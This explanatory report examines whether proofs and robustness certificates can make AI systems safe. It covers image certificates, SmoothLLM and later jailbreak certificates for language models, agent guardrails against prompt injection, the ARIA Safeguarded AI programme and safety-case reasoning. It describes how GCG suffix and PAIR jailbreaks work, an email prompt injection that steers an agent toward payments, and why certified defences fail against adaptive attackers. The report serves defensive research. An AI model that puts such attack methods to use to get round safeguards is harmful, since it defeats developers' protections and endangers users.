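Mangal and colleagues' other main claim is that certification ends the "cat-and-mouse game" in which a new attack defeats each new defence. They support it with a theorem that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy against every attacker who stays within the radius, including those using methods not yet invented.

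The theorem assumes that no change within the radius alters the true label. This assumption was false for the digit network, which is why its certified accuracy could be 87% while its agreement with people was 12%. The assumption is usually reasonable for the small radii that researchers can certify on photographs.

Certificates also make claims easier to refute. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one counterexample within the radius disproves a certified claim. A claim of 90% accuracy under attack already allows for failures, so no single failure can disprove it. Such a figure also doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack. When Jung and Szyller planted mislabelled examples in the training data of an attack-tested model, small changes restored the original label for 91% of those the model had learned, compared with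 a standard attack success rate of 37% for the same model. The planted examples were meant to be weak points, so the higher figure does not describe ordinary pictures, but attackers also look for weak points.

Mangal and colleagues are right that certification ends the contest between attackers and defenders within the certified radius, provided the verifier is sound and the product runs the certified model. The contest has continued outside the radius, where attacks have progressed from Ghiasi and colleagues' to Vo and colleagues'. Cullen and colleagues' criticism is strongest outside the radius, because a developer who advertises a certified model rarely controls whether an attacker stays within it.

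### Use in practice

There seems to be no published reply to the 2025 position paper, and no public record of a deployed product whose safety depended on a robustness certificate. Mangal and colleagues, who support certification, wrote in 2023 that certified defences "are not widely adopted" and that the practical impact of the research was unclear.

One likely reason is the amount of computation required. Mangal and colleagues consider most methods too slow to certify inputs as they arrive, and recommend Lipschitz methods, which some of them helped develop. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) argues that certifying every input is wasteful when most are clean, and proposes keeping the overall probability of certification failure low across inputs. That may suit ordinary traffic, but a guarantee averaged over expected inputs is weaker against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

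Without deployments, nobody can compare how often certified and uncertified models fail against real attackers. Cryptographers learned that the padding in TLS and the coordinates in Bluetooth could be exploited because people attacked systems that were in use. Certified models have so far faced mostly researchers, who usually state their threat model in advance and keep to it.

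## Can a language model be certified?

No published certificate shows that a leading language model will refuse every harmful request. Researchers have certified narrower claims about models with seven or eight billion parameters, usually that changing a few characters or words will not turn a refusal into a harmful answer. One of these certificates depends on an assumption that later measurements contradicted, and another on a mathematical mistake.

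### Why methods for images do not carry over

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to pictures, which works because pixel values can change by small amounts. Tokens can't, so Gaussian noise is not well defined for text, as Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Smoothing methods for text instead randomly hide, delete or replace parts of the prompt, then take a vote on the results.

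The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". Replacing this word with "polite" can make a model misjudge the review, and a certificate should rule that out. But replacing "always" with "never", which also changes only one word, can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and then the model's answer should change.

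The mathematics is harder too. With Gaussian noise, the guaranteed vote share falls smoothly as the attacker's change grows, so a short formula gives the radius. Delattre and colleagues explain that random edits to text instead give each possible altered text its own separate probability. In the worst case, the model's correct answers all fall on the texts that the attacker's change makes rarest. Finding that case means choosing texts with different probabilities to fill a quota, which is a version of the knapsack problem.

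Exact verifiers do not need random noise, but they cannot handle large language models. Most language models are transformers, and α,β-CROWN performed poorly even on the competition's small transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters. A model with seven billion parameters is more than 90,000 times larger.

A language model's open-ended output causes a different problem. A road-sign reader picks one label from a list, so a certificate can guarantee that the label stays the same. A language model can word a harmless reply in countless ways, so guaranteeing the same reply to every similar prompt would be pointless. Researchers therefore certify the answer to a yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether the model refused.

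Someone still has to decide which answers are harmful, and no formula does this. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that some biology laboratory protocols serve both beneficial and dangerous experiments, and that people can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, says that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these typically have no mathematical form.

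In practice, a second model often acts as the judge. Cheng and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, together with a search for certain phrases. The resulting certificate covers only the judge's verdict. If the judge misclassifies a dangerous answer as a refusal, the certificate counts that answer as safe.

### SmoothLLM

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In 2023 Alexander Robey and three colleagues proposed SmoothLLM, the first defence against jailbreaks with a formal certificate. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, describe how it works:

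1. The system makes several copies of the user's prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. The language model answers every copy.
3. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. The system takes the majority verdict and returns one of the answers that agrees with it.

The method is aimed at attacks that add a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. One such attack, GCG, finds suffixes that often look like nonsense but make the model comply. Changing a few characters in such a suffix can stop it working.

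The original certificate assumes this fragility. It requires the suffix to be k-unstable, meaning that changing at least k of its characters always makes the jailbreak fail. The rest of the proof is a calculation of how likely the random edits are to change that many characters in most of the copies.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two language models with seven billion parameters each, using attacks based on 500 malicious prompts. The success rate fell gradually as they changed more characters and levelled off above zero. For GCG attacks on Llama 2, with the changed characters scattered at random, this curve fitted the results:

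*success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013*

It gives a success rate of about 4.4% after six changes and 2.0% after ten. The rate never falls below 1.3%, however many characters change, so no value of k makes the original assumption true for these attacks.

### The replacement certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption that an attack "always fails" with the assumption that it "fails with probability at least 1 − ε", where ε is the residual success rate the developer will tolerate. Setting ε to zero gives the original assumption. Their example for the new certificate is an organisation that wants to stop at least 95% of GCG-style attacks on Llama 2.

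1. The organisation decides to tolerate a residual rate of 5%, so ε = 0.05.
2. The fitted curve drops below 5% at about 5.5 changed characters, so k = 6.
3. The prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 are the attacker's suffix. SmoothLLM changes 10% of the prompt, or 24 characters, and on average ten of them fall in the suffix. At least six do so in about 97.8% of copies.
4. A copy therefore resists the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%.
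5. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies resist. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that ten copies are typically enough for a defence probability of 95%.

Ten copies are more than enough under these assumptions. If each copy independently resists with probability 93%, the chance that at least five of the ten resist is above 99.99%. Even with three copies, the chance that at least two resist is about 98.6%. The organisation could reach almost any target by adding a few more copies, so the certificate is only as reliable as the 5% figure in the first step.

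### What the 95% depends on

The 5% is an average over many attack prompts, while the formula needs a figure for each one. Suppose 100 attacks have an average success rate of 5%. If each attack succeeds on 5% of its copies, the vote stops nearly all of them. If five attacks succeed on every copy and the other 95 never succeed, the average is the same, but those five get through however many copies the system makes. The fitted curve would be the same in both cases. The formula's defence probability applies to a new attack only if that attack is itself fragile.

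The figure also applies only to the type of attack that Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured. They tested a second attack, PAIR, which uses a language model to reword a request until the target complies. Its prompts work through their meaning, which a few spelling mistakes usually don't change, so the success rate fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say developers must fit the curve again for each combination of model, attack and type of edit.

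The type of edit matters a great deal. When SmoothLLM changed a continuous block of characters in GCG attacks on Llama 2, the fitted curve fell below 5% only after 28 changes and levelled off at 4.3%. The system in the example makes only 24 changes.

Finally, the threat model assumes that the attacker cannot see the random edits or adjust the suffix in response to them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that adaptive attacks are possible in theory, but they follow Robey and colleagues in expecting them to be difficult. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM has an obvious reason to look for prompts that still work after random edits, and PAIR's prompts already withstand such edits better than GCG's, though they weren't designed to.

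SmoothLLM's 95% is therefore closer to a test result than to the guarantees for images, because it depends on how past attackers behaved. When randomized smoothing certifies an image, the guarantee covers any change an attacker makes within the radius, and the only uncertainty comes from the developer's own sampling.

### Assumptions that nearly restate the conclusion

People can learn almost nothing new from a valid proof if its assumption is close to its conclusion. SmoothLLM's original proof assumes that changing enough characters stops an attack, and concludes that randomly changing characters will probably stop it. The rest of the proof only counts how many changes land in the attack's suffix.

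The assumption and the conclusion are much further apart in the proof for Full Domain Hash, because the assumption is about arithmetic and the conclusion is about forged messages. Mathematicians studied the arithmetic for reasons unrelated to this signature scheme, so their failure to undo RSA is independent evidence for the assumption.

Schnorr's blind signatures are a closer comparison, because few people had any reason to study the ROS problem apart from that scheme. The assumption that the ROS problem is hard stood for twenty years, while SmoothLLM's assumption was disproved after two, which took only a direct measurement.

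The replacement assumption is better because it includes a number that anyone can check. But Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured that number on attacks that nobody had designed to survive random edits. The assumption would need evidence like RSA's, from skilled attackers who had spent years trying and failing to write jailbreaks that survive such edits.

### Certificates proposed since late 2025

Cheng and colleagues try to avoid assumptions about attackers. Their method hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens from the model, repeats this many times, and takes a vote on whether to refuse. It leaves the developer's instructions visible and assumes the attacker cannot change them. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to handle incomplete prompts, and reported certificates against changes to an average of about 15 tokens when the model saw 70% of the prompt.

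The theorem behind these certificates is wrong. Let ρ be the probability that none of the attacker's tokens appear in a random selection. The proof correctly shows that the winning verdict is safe if its lead in the vote is greater than 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem only requires a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to meet.

For example, if the model receives 70% of the tokens each time, a single token from the attacker appears in 70% of the selections. If that token changes the model's verdict whenever it appears, it changes most of the votes. The method therefore cannot guarantee safety against even one changed token unless it uses further facts about the model. The next table compares some of the reported radii with the largest radii that the correct condition could support if the vote were unanimous. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and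 reasoning.

| Share of tokens the model sees | Reported median radius, in tokens | Largest radius the correct condition allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

With the correct condition, the method can certify robustness to a few changed tokens only if it hides so much of the prompt that the model becomes much less useful. The experiments with real attacks do not depend on the theorem. With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That is a good test result, but it gives no guarantee against other attacks.

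Wang, Jin and colleagues certify language models against word substitutions, mainly in classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They use the correct condition, but multiply the required lead by a "stability" factor between 0 and 1, which reflects how well randomly chosen synonyms preserve the meaning. A factor of 0.5 halves the required lead, which allows a larger radius. A guarantee against every attacker would need a factor that holds for the worst possible choice of words, and a factor estimated from typical substitutions might not hold in that case.

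Their radius also counts word changes in a shortened text, which a language model produces by ranking the words by importance and dropping the lowest-ranked ones. But an attacker edits the full text, where one new word might alter the ranking and so change several words in the shortened version. A radius of three words therefore does not necessarily cover every three-word change to the original.

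Delattre and colleagues avoid the problem of open-ended output because their certificate covers a safety filter, not the model that writes the answers. They tested it on memes whose text and image are each harmless alone but hateful together. An existing method that samples parts of the text and image separately could not certify any of these examples. The new certificate guarantees that limited changes cannot get an unsafe meme past the filter, provided the filter recognises the original as unsafe.

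Names can make such methods sound stronger than they are. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence that works with any language model, including those whose internal details are secret, and reports that it is effective against adaptive attacks. Testing against adaptive attackers addresses a weakness in the evidence for SmoothLLM, but the results cover only the attackers included in the test. A reviewer who sees the word "guaranteed" should ask which changes the guarantee covers and which assumptions about the model it depends on.

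### Guarantees for the software around a model

A developer can instead accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit the damage. Suppose an assistant reads a user's email and can make payments. An attacker sends an email containing instructions to transfer money, a trick known as prompt injection. The software around the model can track where each piece of data came from, and refuse to pay any account whose number came from an email rather than the user. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed controls of this kind for AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions.

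Ordinary code enforces this rule, so a proof about it needs no definition of "harmful" and no analysis of the model. The proof holds even if the email fools the model completely. But the model could still give the user a false summary of the email, or do something harmful that the rules allow.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. Monitoring an agent while it runs is the most mature approach and the only one that developers have demonstrably used in real products, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, which tested agents handling customer transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in agents completing the whole task safely. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and then find that a rule prevents it from booking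 the replacement.

The rules are another weak point. Developers often write them in plain language and use a model to translate them into a formal language. According to the review, the translations are usually grammatically correct but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can create false assurance. The specification errors in libcrux were similar, but people could check those with a little arithmetic.

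Proofs about ordinary code have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years. Easier proofs could let developers verify much more of the software that confines an agent, but they would not cover the model running inside it.

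### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, as well as about its code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
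- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model might describe how voltages respond to changes in supply and demand, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout. The guarantee could be a proof or a bound on that probability. A robustness certificate is a very small example of the same structure. Its world model is the assumption that an attacker can change the picture by at most r, its specification is that the label must not change, and its verifier is a program such as α,β-CROWN.

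Dalrymple and colleagues say that how much detail the world model needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. The model need not describe everything, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of caution by allowing for more possibilities than will occur.

That requirement is hard to meet even for a power grid. For a chatbot that millions of people use, the world model would have to describe how people might act on its answers. Alur and colleagues describe several difficulties that apply to this proposal, though they do not single it out for criticism. Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems and require assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more practical, but they can miss rare events and may fail when conditions change. The workshop's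 participants could not agree on a concise definition of safety. They also warned that exaggerating the worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe, which is a direct risk of a world model that deliberately allows for too much.

Supporters accept some of this. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a British research programme based on similar ideas. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting researchers to apply for funding, Ammann writes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". AI may speed up the search for proofs, but that does not settle what to prove.

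The approach is most convincing for tasks that people can describe precisely. Song and colleagues discuss a related idea in which an AI system writes part of what it has learned as ordinary code that a verifier can check. They compare the system to a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the method their own brain uses to recognise their mother. Much of what makes language models useful is knowledge of the second kind.

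### The change of plan at ARIA

The largest public test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, backed the programme with £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024 when Dalrymple led the programme, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would persuade other countries that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposals before anyone acts on them.

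In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. The programme no longer needed to pay for many of the abilities it wanted, because commercial models would probably soon have them. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled training went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

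The plan for the gatekeeper changed too. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on it has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

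According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme will end in late 2027.

ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and neither of the reasons it gives for the decision is that the mathematics failed. But the programme will now produce much less evidence on whether anyone can guarantee how an advanced AI system behaves in the physical world. It will mainly show how far AI can extend proofs about software, which already had a record of success. Even that depends partly on the models that write the proofs. Ammann lists how much AI agents can help the programme without being trusted blindly as an open question.

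### Whether the Singapore judgement still holds

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes. Song and colleagues write in their summary of the results that "with current models and methods", formal verification and other techniques for quantifying risk could not provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems would behave, though further research might make this possible.

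The judgement still appears to hold in December 2026. The correct part of Cheng and colleagues' mathematics supports a radius of at most six tokens, for an eight-billion-parameter model given only a tenth of the prompt. SmoothLLM's 95% applies to a known type of attack on a smaller model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which appeared sixteen months after the Singapore meeting, concludes that no current approach to verifying agents is simultaneously sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while keeping the agent useful.

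Software is different because a library's developer can write down exactly what it means for a program to stay within its own memory, and an AI system can then search for a proof. Song and colleagues had already listed proofs about AI-written code and about the systems that contain AI as promising directions, and Anthropic's 123 libraries show how quickly such work can now grow. Nobody has yet defined as exactly what it means for a language model's answer to be harmless, so writing proofs faster does not remove the main obstacle to certifying language models.

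## How much confidence can a proof add to a safety case?

A proof can add a lot of confidence to one step of a safety case but very little to the case's conclusion. The road-sign reader is a fairer test than a language model, because researchers can certify it and people agree on what a stop sign means. Suppose a carmaker claims that its car will respond safely to a tampered sign, and offers certificates for a set of photographs as evidence.

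### From the certificate to the car

The carmaker needs six steps to get from the certificates to that claim:

1. The theorem holds. Reviewers need a published proof that other people, or a proof-checking program, have checked. For smoothing, they also need the error rate of the sampling. A mistake like the one in Cheng and colleagues' theorem about language models would defeat this step.
2. The verifier is sound. The carmaker can run a second verifier, search for attacks inside the certified radius, and report how the tool has done in competitions. One picture within the radius that gets a different label would defeat this step, and would cast doubt on every other certificate from the same tool.
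3. The car runs the model that the verifier analysed. Evidence includes a matching file, matching arithmetic, and tests of the software that crops and resizes the camera's pictures. A new chip or a library update could defeat this step.
4. Attackers stay within the certified limits. No proof about the network can establish this. The carmaker needs physical trials in which testers may use any method, and reports of what people have done to real signs. A single sticker can defeat it.
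5. The certified answer is correct. The carmaker needs accuracy figures from labelled photographs of the roads where the car will drive. A stop sign with a certificate for "speed limit" would defeat this step.
6. A stable, correct answer makes the car respond safely. The evidence comes from tests of the whole vehicle. This step fails if the car reads the sign too late to brake, for example.

For some ordinary software, engineers can prove much of step 3. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors, which are small programs that watch a vehicle while it operates and react if the vehicle breaks a rule. Whenever Copilot translates a monitor into C code, the tool tries to prove that the compiled code gives the same outputs as the original. It exposed several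 bugs in Copilot, including a function that returned 1 for an input of zero when it should have returned 0. The tool does not check whether the monitor enforces the rule the engineers had in mind, which Scott and colleagues treat as a separate question.

Step 4 is usually the weakest. Alur and colleagues point out that in practice pictures change because of rain, fog or people altering the scene. A certificate against stickers would help, but the carmaker would still need evidence about how many stickers attackers use and how large they are.

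### Adding up the doubts

Suppose, for illustration, that a smoothing certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, and that there is a 5% chance that at least one of the assumptions linking it to the car fails. If these risks are independent, the chance that everything holds is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 94.9%, which leaves a total doubt of about 5.1%. A sharper theorem that cuts the certificate's error to one in a million would only reduce the total doubt to 5.0%. Halving the doubt about the assumptions would instead reduce the total to 2.6%.

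The next table gives each of the six steps its own illustrative doubt, and compares two ways the carmaker could improve the case.

| Step | Initial doubt | With a perfect theorem and verifier | With half the doubt about attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem holds | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| The verifier is sound | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| The car runs the analysed model | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Attackers stay within the limits | 20% | 20% | 10% |
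| The certified answer is correct | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A correct answer makes the car safe | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Total doubt, at most | 28.0% | 27.4% | 18.0% |

The total is an upper limit because the car may still respond safely even if a step fails and the argument no longer supports the claim. Commercial cars usually did respond safely when Wang and colleagues tested sign-hiding attacks on them.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to one claim in a safety case for an advanced AI model, that the developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim rests on three pieces of evidence and four justifications for the reasoning. For illustration, the paper assigns confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence and similar values to the justifications.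 Multiplying all seven gives about 20% confidence in the claim, while adding up the doubts leaves none. To reach 95% by either method, each component would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and a complete safety case has many more components.

Multiplication assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that their components are, since the same team and budget might support several of them. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts gives a valid upper limit on the total doubt even if the components are dependent.

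Both methods penalize thoroughness, because every extra step with any doubt lowers the result. A carmaker that left out the step about attackers could report a total doubt of 8% instead of 28%. Reviewers therefore need to look for missing steps before they compare totals.

The total also doesn't show how many signs a failure would affect. Sampling errors affect only a few certificates, but if attackers use stickers, the certificates are irrelevant to every sign the attackers target, on every car of that model.

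### Possible perfection

Safety engineers had to combine proofs with test results long before robustness certificates existed. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains that random testing can measure failure rates down to about one in 10,000. The most critical aircraft functions must fail less often than about once in a billion flight hours, and by one estimate, testing for that would take 114,000 years. A proof seems to offer more than testing, but it states that something is always true and doesn't give a failure probability to compare with the safety target.

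Bev Littlewood, who studies software reliability, suggested that assessors could treat a proof as evidence that a component is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail however long people use it, and then estimate the probability that it is not perfect. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed how to combine this probability with test results.

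Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system had a complex software channel with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one, and either could shut down the reactor. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Both must fail for the reactor to keep running when it should shut down. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

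*chance that the system fails ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)*

Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels to find how often both will fail. An emergency that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other, so if each fails once in a thousand emergencies, both will probably fail more than once in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby add a further term, C, for causes that could defeat both channels at once, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements. They suggest that values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure and 1 in 100 for B's imperfection are plausible and conservative:

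*0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002*

The system would then fail at most about once in 50,000 emergencies. If a better proof made B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect, the bound would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000, because C would not change.

#### Applying it to a sign reader

The sign reader can't be the possibly perfect component, since tests already show that it makes mistakes, but it could be channel A in a system with a simpler safeguard. For example, on a shuttle bus that runs on a closed site where no sign allows more than 30 km/h, a short program could limit the bus to that speed, whatever the sign reader reports. Engineers could plausibly prove that this program is correct, and the bus would exceed 30 km/h only if the sign reader made a mistake and the limiter was imperfect. A faulty speedometer could make both fail, so it belongs in C.

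The figure for channel A must come from tests in which each kind of situation occurs as often as in real use, as Littlewood and Rushby require. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the situation. If the attacker can make the sign reader fail at will, the chance that A fails is 1, and with the same illustrative figures, the product rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Against such an attacker, the proof about the limiter supports the safety case far more than any test of the sign reader on ordinary signs.

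#### Where the numbers come from

The main objection is that nobody knows how to estimate the probability that a component is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-verified software, but concede that assessors have no experience with such estimates. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of similar earlier systems. That might work for reactor protection software, but certified sign readers have no such record.

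A proof of correctness does not establish perfection either, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby's definition of perfection also requires that the engineers chose the right requirements.

Another objection is that an assessor's doubts about the two channels may be related. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and lose confidence in B too. Littlewood and Rushby make C large enough to cover such links, but *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper that Littlewood co-wrote, still treats the problem as unresolved.

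Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found an alternative that does not assume independence. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies, and 90% confident that the chance of B being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million. There may be as much as a 15% chance that this failure rate is wrong, and a reviewer should give that chance at least as much attention as the rate itself.

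### What a proof delivers to its users

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) asks what users gain from a proof about software. It starts from the fact that a proof is about a mathematical model, and that only observation can show whether a real product behaves like that model.

Their main example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with extensive machine-checked proofs. The proofs let a reviewer largely ignore about 7,500 lines of code and concentrate on the assumptions. A sound robustness certificate does something similar on a smaller scale.

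In one seL4 paper, researchers warned that their proof could miss a leak through parts of the processor that seL4 never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on hardware for which they had verified seL4. The warning accurately described where a leak could be, but did not prevent one.

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three kinds of assumption, and a proof about the sign reader depends on all three. Some are about conditions the developer can control, such as which build the car runs. Others are about the attacker, such as the largest change they can make to a picture. The rest are about how the world works, such as whether the chip performs to its specification. Murray and van Oorschot warn that assumptions about attackers create a moral hazard, because a developer can make a proof succeed by assuming a weaker attacker. With a robustness certificate, the developer can do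 this just by choosing a smaller radius.

Making a system provable can also make it less useful. One of seL4's security proofs applies only if users turn off interrupts, the signals that hardware devices normally send to the processor, and many users need them. For certified networks, the main drawback is lower accuracy, which affects users even if the attackers they face don't stay within the certified limits.

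Murray and van Oorschot found no way to measure how much a proof is worth when one of its assumptions fails. For a robustness certificate, that worth depends on which assumption fails. A certificate with a wide margin probably still holds if the car's chip rounds slightly differently from the verifier, but it guarantees nothing against a sticker.

Few users can make these distinctions. In February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" and "bug free", although the project states on its website that its proofs don't guarantee this. Experts find it hard too. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

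### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

A team that has to show a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, considers this confirmation bias one of their main problems. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases but find this one credible.

The Nimrod is the best-known example. In 2006, leaking fuel touched a hot pipe and started a fire that destroyed the aircraft. The danger had existed in the design for decades, and the safety case should have identified it. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000,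 and that the assumption of safety rested on 30 years of successful flying.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the engineers and crews who worked with the Nimrod had no part in preparing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave concluded that such documents had become self-fulfilling, because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. He still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommended renaming them "Risk Cases".

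Certificates could make this bias worse. A carmaker might submit 10,000 true certificates, which would look like overwhelming evidence even though they all support the same few steps in the argument. Certificates are also easier to produce than evidence about what attackers will do, so a team under pressure may keep adding to the part of its case that is already strongest. In the illustrative table, even perfect certificates would remove only 0.6 percentage points of doubt.

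### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a method for safety cases that makes people look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. They designed it after seeing ordinary safety cases work poorly for systems such as self-driving vehicles. Under their "indefeasibility criterion", people should accept a claim only when they have looked thoroughly for defeaters and no remaining doubt could plausibly overturn it. The finished case lists the defeaters and the answers to them.

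Some defeaters undercut the reasoning for a claim, and others rebut the claim itself. A difference in how the verifier and the car round numbers undercuts the argument from the certificate to the car, but the car may still read every sign correctly. A photograph of a sign that the car's system misreads after a tiny change rebuts the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want most steps to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This makes gaps easier to see. For example, "The label does not change under small alterations, so the car is safe" is not deductive. To make it deductive, a writer has to add the missing premises about attackers, correct answers and braking.

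*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a method in which people address confirmation bias by developing counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. The paper also argues that no single number can express confidence in a case, and that reviewers should weigh the positive evidence, the negative evidence and the remaining doubts.

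Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 in their own study. They found credible numbers very hard to obtain, but thought that trying to produce them improved the safety case. They recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters, and that developers prioritise these by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. For the sign reader, developers would probably deal with stickers well before verifier bugs.

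Lee and colleagues treat formal methods as one of seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, alongside others such as experiments, expert judgement and data from real use. They also warn that a supplier may update a model in ways the customer can't control, so the product in use may no longer be the one the safety case describes.

It is uncertain whether any of this makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues note that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost.

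### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs quickly, as Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries showed. Reviewers do not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program checks every step. The checker can be very small. Rushby mentions one with a core of about 400 lines, which researchers have proved sound.

However, errors in proofs were already the smallest problem. From personal experience, Rushby ranks incorrectly written specifications as the greatest danger in formal verification, followed by gaps in what the proof covers and then, much less serious, verification tools that accept false proofs. He thinks careful work could reduce the probability of each of the first two to about 1 in 10,000 and the third to 1 in 100,000. Eliminating the third would then reduce the total by only about 5%.

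AI-written proofs can help more with gaps in coverage. A carmaker could afford to verify the code that crops and resizes pictures, and the verifier too. It could also repeat the proofs after every update. Murray and van Oorschot note that changing one line of code can invalidate large parts of a proof.

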